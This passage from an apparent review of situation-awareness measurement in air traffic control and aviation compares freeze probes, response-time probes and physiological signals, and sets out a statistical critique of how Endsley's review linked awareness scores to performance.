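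Control questions would separate the explanations better. Suppose controllers take 4 seconds to answer a question about a conflict in light traffic and 6 seconds in heavy traffic, while their answers to an equally simple question unrelated to the traffic slow from 1.5 to 3 seconds. Then 1.5 of the 2 extra seconds probably come from being busy, and only half a second is left as possible evidence of poorer SA. If answers to the control question didn't slow, the full 2 seconds would be possible evidence of poorer SA.

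Response times can also reflect habits. In the second half of the *Reactivity Effects* experiment, every group received the same mixture of questions. Students who had previously answered only projection questions still took longer than those who had practised on comprehension questions or the mixture. The researchers think these students had learned to check the screen carefully before answering. If so, their slow times partly reflected caution, which SPAM would record as poor SA.

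### SAGAT as current best practice

Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as the best current practice when the researcher can stop the task. They advise at least two or three freezes per scenario, three to six minutes apart, with about 10 to 15 queries per freeze. They also want researchers to publish their queries.

Their recommendation needs a serious qualification, because the evidence they present for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it. They consider this less worrying because she summarised more than 200 studies by many different researchers. That helps with the quality of the original data, but Endsley still decided which differences a measure ought to detect, which studies had used SAGAT properly, and which samples were too small. Other researchers could rescore the studies without knowing which measure each had used, and see whether the gap between the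 measures remains. Bakdash and colleagues raise a separate statistical objection about the correlations with performance.

Moens and colleagues also point out that choosing the queries is subjective, even though the scoring is objective. An expert decides what controllers need to know, and a poor choice can produce precise scores on unimportant facts. Published studies may use better queries than most practitioners would write, so SAGAT could be less sensitive in ordinary use than in Endsley's review. Many researchers validate other tools against SAGAT, which makes agreement with SAGAT look like accuracy even if both tools miss the same thing.

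Freezes might change SA itself, too. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that queries can act as retrieval cues. A controller who hears "Which aircraft will come too close?" may think about Flight 12 and Flight 47 for the first time, and look for them when the screen comes back. Performance could stay the same or improve, so Endsley's intrusiveness studies don't rule this out. An experimenter could test for this by stopping the simulation at the same point for two groups, only one of which had answered queries earlier, and comparing their scores. The *Reactivity Effects* study describes an experiment in which Bacon and Strybel varied whether SPAM questions concerned upcoming events and found no consistent effect on how people handled those events.

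### Measuring SA without a freeze

Physiological sensors could avoid the interruption. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025), Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, tested two brain measures against SAGAT. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) in 29 people and blood oxygenation in the brain (fNIRS) in 24, with 18 people in both groups. Participants performed simulated cockpit tasks at three levels of difficulty and also spent time just monitoring automation.

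An EEG index of engagement predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers accounted for workload, difficulty, performance and individual differences. SPAM needs this kind of check, which tests whether a measure contains information about SA beyond its relation to workload. The fNIRS measure did not correlate with SA. SAGAT scores during monitoring were about half those during active work, consistent with Endsley and Kiris's explanation that people lose track when they only watch a machine.

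EEG also distinguished active work from monitoring with 76 percent accuracy. There were three active conditions and one monitoring condition, so if each contributed the same amount of data, always guessing "active" would be right 75 percent of the time. The 76 percent is therefore impressive only if the researchers balanced the two categories.

Smith (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, combined brain, body and behavioural signals from 31 people flying a simulated aircraft. The models' Q², the share of variation they predicted in unseen scores, was 0.36 for total SA, 0.14 for Level 1, 0.00 for Level 2 (comprehension) and 0.26 for Level 3. All four models beat models trained on shuffled scores, which Smith took as evidence that the signals help predict every level. But a Q² of zero means that predicting the average score for everyone would have worked as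 well, so the sensors had no practical value for predicting comprehension.

Even the better results don't make freezes unnecessary yet, because researchers need SAGAT scores to train and check these models. If a SAGAT query measures memory or misses something important, a model trained on its scores will have the same flaw. A working system could still help in real operations, where SAGAT is impossible, by warning a supervisor that a controller is probably losing situation awareness, though it couldn't identify which flight the controller had missed.

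## Studies relating awareness scores to performance

If situation awareness matters, people who have more of it should usually do the job better. Endsley's 2021 review therefore also counted how often each measure's scores were related to performance, which she called predictiveness. She found 53 comparisons in 46 papers and scored them much as she had scored sensitivity, with half a point for a marginal result. The total was 89.6 percent, or 47.5 points out of 53. She also averaged the correlations for each technique:

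| Technique | Mean r | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries at the end of a trial | .533 | .522 to .545 |
| SAGAT | .459 | .432 to .487 |
| SPAM | .411 | .368 to .454 |

Seven papers compared SAGAT and SPAM directly. Two favoured SAGAT, two favoured SPAM and three had mixed results, so they give no reason to prefer either technique for predicting performance.

Endsley counted an SA measure as predictive if any SA score was related to any performance measure in the study. She did this because not all SA is relevant to all performance. A controller who knows the aircraft's altitudes should let fewer of them get too close to each other, but that knowledge may not affect how long aircraft wait to enter the sector. Most studies also record only a few kinds of performance, so they may miss the outcome that a particular piece of knowledge affects.

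This is a reasonable view of SA. The trouble is that Endsley used the results themselves to decide which relations were relevant.

### One success is enough

Bakdash and colleagues first object to Endsley's scoring. A paper that reports ten correlations gets a full point whether one or all ten are significant. Conventional vote counting, which methodologists already advise against, takes one result per paper and subtracts a point when a significant result is in the wrong direction. Endsley tested only for positive correlations, so she subtracted no points for negative ones.

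The more correlations a paper reports, the more likely it is to score a point. Bakdash and colleagues worked this out for a typical paper, with 24 participants and three correlations for each SA measure. If the true correlation is .29, a single one-tailed test (one that looks only for a positive relation) has a 41 percent chance of reaching significance. The chance that at least one of three does so is

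1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

The calculation assumes that the three tests are independent. In practice they use the same participants, so their results tend to agree, and the true chance is lower. If the results correlated at .5, the chance would be about 66 percent. But many papers reported more than three correlations, which raises the chance. With six independent tests, it would be 96 percent.

If the true correlation were .46, a single test would have about a 75 percent chance of giving a statistically significant result, and three independent tests would have about a 98 percent chance of giving at least one. Endsley's 89.6 percent therefore doesn't show whether the relation is modest or strong. It is better evidence that some relation exists. If there were none, only 14 percent of papers with three independent tests would have at least one significant result. That share would rise to 40 percent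 with ten tests, and selective publication would raise it further.

### Averaging only the successes

A more serious problem with the mean correlations is that, for each paper, Endsley averaged only the significant and marginally significant correlations. Papers with no such correlations contributed nothing to the mean.

In a hypothetical study of 24 people with correlations of .45, .20 and .05, only the first correlation would be significant, so Endsley's method would record .45 for the study. The average of all three is .23.

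With 24 participants, a correlation has to reach about .34 to be significant on a one-tailed test, or .27 to be marginal, so with this filter no study of that size can have an average below .27. The significant correlations from such studies would average about .47 if the true correlation were .29, and about .42 if it were zero. Including marginal results lowers both figures by about .05. A mean of .46 is therefore close to what the filter would produce from a true correlation of .29, and not far from what it would produce from a true correlation of zero.

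The floor also depends on sample size. With only 12 participants, a correlation must reach about .50 to be significant. A technique that researchers happened to use in smaller studies would therefore tend to have a higher mean correlation, which makes Endsley's ranking of the techniques hard to interpret.

Endsley's confidence intervals also look far too narrow. To estimate a correlation of .459 as precisely as her SAGAT interval implies, a single study would need about 3,200 participants. Matching the precision of her interval for end-of-trial queries would take about 15,000. Removing the low correlations makes the research look more consistent than it is.

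### Using all the reported correlations

Bakdash and colleagues then went back to Endsley's papers and included every correlation they could. They dropped seven papers that didn't report a usable correlation and one that used an SA measure found in no other paper. The remaining 38 contained 241 correlations. Only 117 were significant and positive, so filtering by significance would discard more than half the evidence.

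They used a model that accounts for several correlations coming from the same paper. The mean correlation was .29, compared with an overall mean of .46 they calculated from Endsley's results. The gap was clear for SAGAT and end-of-trial queries but smaller for SPAM, where the confidence intervals partly overlapped. SAGAT's small lead over SPAM in Endsley's table may therefore come from the filter.

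The 95 percent prediction interval, the range where the true correlation in a new comparison is likely to fall, ran from −.19 to .66. A confidence interval, by contrast, shows how precisely researchers know the average. The prediction interval includes tasks in which SA scores predict performance well and tasks in which people with higher scores do slightly worse, so the average is a poor guide to how well SA scores will predict performance in any particular control room.

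Bakdash and colleagues also estimated that 92 percent of the correlations were below Endsley's overall mean of .46, which is hard to reconcile with their prediction interval. If the true correlations are roughly normally distributed, that interval implies that about a fifth of them should be above .46, not 8 percent. The main result doesn't depend on the 92 percent estimate.

The reanalysis has limits, most of which Bakdash and colleagues acknowledge. They started from Endsley's list of papers, so it was not a systematic review. Ten of those papers, with 79 correlations, treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One had 10 participants but tested its correlation as though it had 54. Bakdash and colleagues kept these results, which they consider generally uninterpretable, to make the comparison with Endsley fair.

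They also found 139 correlations in 14 papers that the original researchers had evidently tested but not reported in detail, usually because they weren't significant. The reanalysis leaves these out, so even .29 is probably too high. If the missing correlations averaged .10, a simple average of all 380 would be about .22.

Measurement error, by contrast, lowers correlations. If SAGAT had a reliability of .5 and the performance measure .7 (invented values), an observed correlation of .29 would correspond to a true correlation of about .49. Endsley could therefore be right that SA matters a great deal even if SAGAT scores predict performance only modestly. She would need reliability data to show this, and measurement error would not justify discarding the non-significant results.

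### Larger meta-analyses

Bakdash and five co-authors (2021, in print 2022) followed the critique with a systematic meta-analysis of 678 correlations from 77 papers, covering ten SA measures. The mean correlation was .26, with a plausible range for individual effects of −.15 to .60. In an earlier draft, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had found a similar mean of .24 from 492 correlations in 38 papers.

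With a correlation of .26, the person with the higher SA score in a pair also performs better about 58 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a correlation of .46. At either level, an employer could not pick out the better controller with much confidence from one test.

In Green and colleagues' summary of results for individual measures, SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance to similar extents, while SART's relation with performance was significant but weak. SABARS, in which an observer does the rating, predicted overall mission performance, but MARS, the self-rating for infantry missions, did not.

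SART scores are weakly related to performance, but this doesn't show that SART measures knowledge, because people who know how well they did may rate themselves accordingly. Ratings by an observer who has watched the task have the same problem. SAGAT is less prone to this bias, though someone who is already performing badly may face a more complicated situation and find the questions harder.

Bakdash and his co-authors conclude that improving SA may not meaningfully improve performance, and that major theories of SA may need revising. Their warning about design is sound, because a new display that raises SAGAT scores still needs to be tested for its effect on performance. But a correlation between SA and performance doesn't determine how much an intervention will help. A display that reveals one previously invisible conflict could prevent an accident, even if ordinary differences in SA between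 controllers have little effect on their work.

A separate research team later reached a broadly similar result. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Ergonomics* of 87 studies published from 2000 to 2024, found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance. Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of about .3 moderate and one of about .5 large, so "moderate" fits the estimates of .26 and .29 better than Endsley's. The finding on performance rests on only some of the paper's 265 effect sizes, because others concern seven factors thought to influence SA. Of these, task type had the strongest association with SA.

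### Differences between people and changes within a person

Most of these correlations compare people with one another, so they could arise even if awareness doesn't improve performance. People who are more able, experienced or motivated may both know more about the situation and perform better.

In *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management*, Loft, Jooste and colleagues (2018) measured the same people repeatedly, which let them separate differences between people from changes within each person. People with higher SAGAT scores performed better, but when a person's own score rose or fell, their performance didn't reliably change with it.

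If situation awareness directly improves performance, people should perform better than usual when they know more than usual. The failure to find this is weak evidence against the causal claim. A score based on ten queries has a standard error of about 15 percentage points for someone who knows 60 percent of the answers, so a real change in knowledge can easily go undetected. Differences between people are easier to detect than changes within one person because each person's score can be averaged over many queries.

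The result matters most for anyone who wants to use SAGAT to monitor performance over time, because a test can identify the better controllers in a group without showing when one of them is about to make a mistake. Endsley's scoring rule would give a full point for the relation between people, despite the lack of one within people.

### Which knowledge should matter

Both sides can accept that good situation awareness (SA) doesn't guarantee good performance. Endsley holds that it raises the chance of a good decision. Well-informed people sometimes make mistakes and poorly informed people sometimes get lucky, which weakens the correlation between SA and performance without showing that SA is unimportant.

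Endsley and Bakdash and colleagues disagree about how to test the theory when some expected relations are not found. Bakdash and colleagues argue that researchers must decide which knowledge is relevant to which outcome before seeing the results. If researchers instead treat a significant correlation as evidence that the knowledge was relevant, and a non-significant one as evidence that it wasn't, no result can count against the theory. They point out that someone could reverse this reasoning, declare only the non-significant results relevant, and conclude that situation awareness never predicts performance.

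In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel had already questioned whether SA theory could be tested. The critique of Endsley's review supports the narrower conclusion that her way of selecting results protected the theory from a test it could fail. Although the theory is probabilistic, it predicts a positive correlation on average, and a large body of fully reported studies could find none. The later meta-analyses did not select results this way, and they found a positive relation. Whether a correlation of .26 is disappointing depends on how strong a relation the theory predicts, and "raises the probability" doesn't specify a strength.

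The reanalysis also allows a rough check of Endsley's explanation. If half the correlations in each paper involved relevant knowledge and averaged .46, and the other half averaged .12, the overall average would be .29 and the true correlations within a paper would have a standard deviation of about .17. Bakdash and colleagues estimated this standard deviation at .11, with a confidence interval from .08 to .14. A smaller relevant group would fit that estimate, for example with three in ten correlations at .46 and the rest at .22. Most of the variation was between papers, which also differed in their tasks, participants and methods.

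Researchers could better test Endsley's explanation with her own method, goal-directed task analysis, which lists the information that each decision requires. They could use it to write down which queries should predict which outcomes. For instance, knowledge of converging courses should predict conflicts more strongly than it predicts delays. Coders who hadn't seen the results could sort the existing correlations in the same way. If the pairs expected to be related had clearly higher correlations than the others, that would support Endsley's explanation.

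In *Ergonomics & Human factors*, de Winter and Eisma (2024) argued that ergonomics was losing credibility and cited the work of Bakdash and his co-authors. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) responded in *Human factors and ergonomics* that Bakdash's work had not considered which kinds of awareness should logically affect which kinds of performance. They repeated the figures of 89 percent and r = .46 from Endsley's review.

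The reply repeats the reason for expecting some correlations to be low, but it doesn't address the objection that averaging only the significant ones inflates the mean. It also describes the review as a meta-analysis of 243 studies, which could suggest that all of them tested the relation with performance, although the predictiveness results came from 46 papers.

In their rejoinder, *Ergonomics and human factors*, de Winter and Eisma (2025) accept that SA measures predict performance. They take .26 as the typical correlation and think it could approach .50 under ideal conditions, such as experiments with many repeated trials. They still object that prediction alone doesn't establish what a test measures. Many kinds of self-ratings, including confidence and workload, correlate with performance at .2 to .5, so a similar correlation for an SA rating may only show that it measures an existing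 concept under a new name.

That objection is strongest against self-ratings. A correct answer about an aircraft's altitude is evidence of knowledge whether or not it predicts performance. But SAGAT scores could still predict performance mainly because able people do well on both the SAGAT and the task. Researchers can check this by also measuring general ability and experience. If SAGAT scores predicted conflicts among equally able and experienced controllers, it would be much harder to dismiss SA as a new name for skill.
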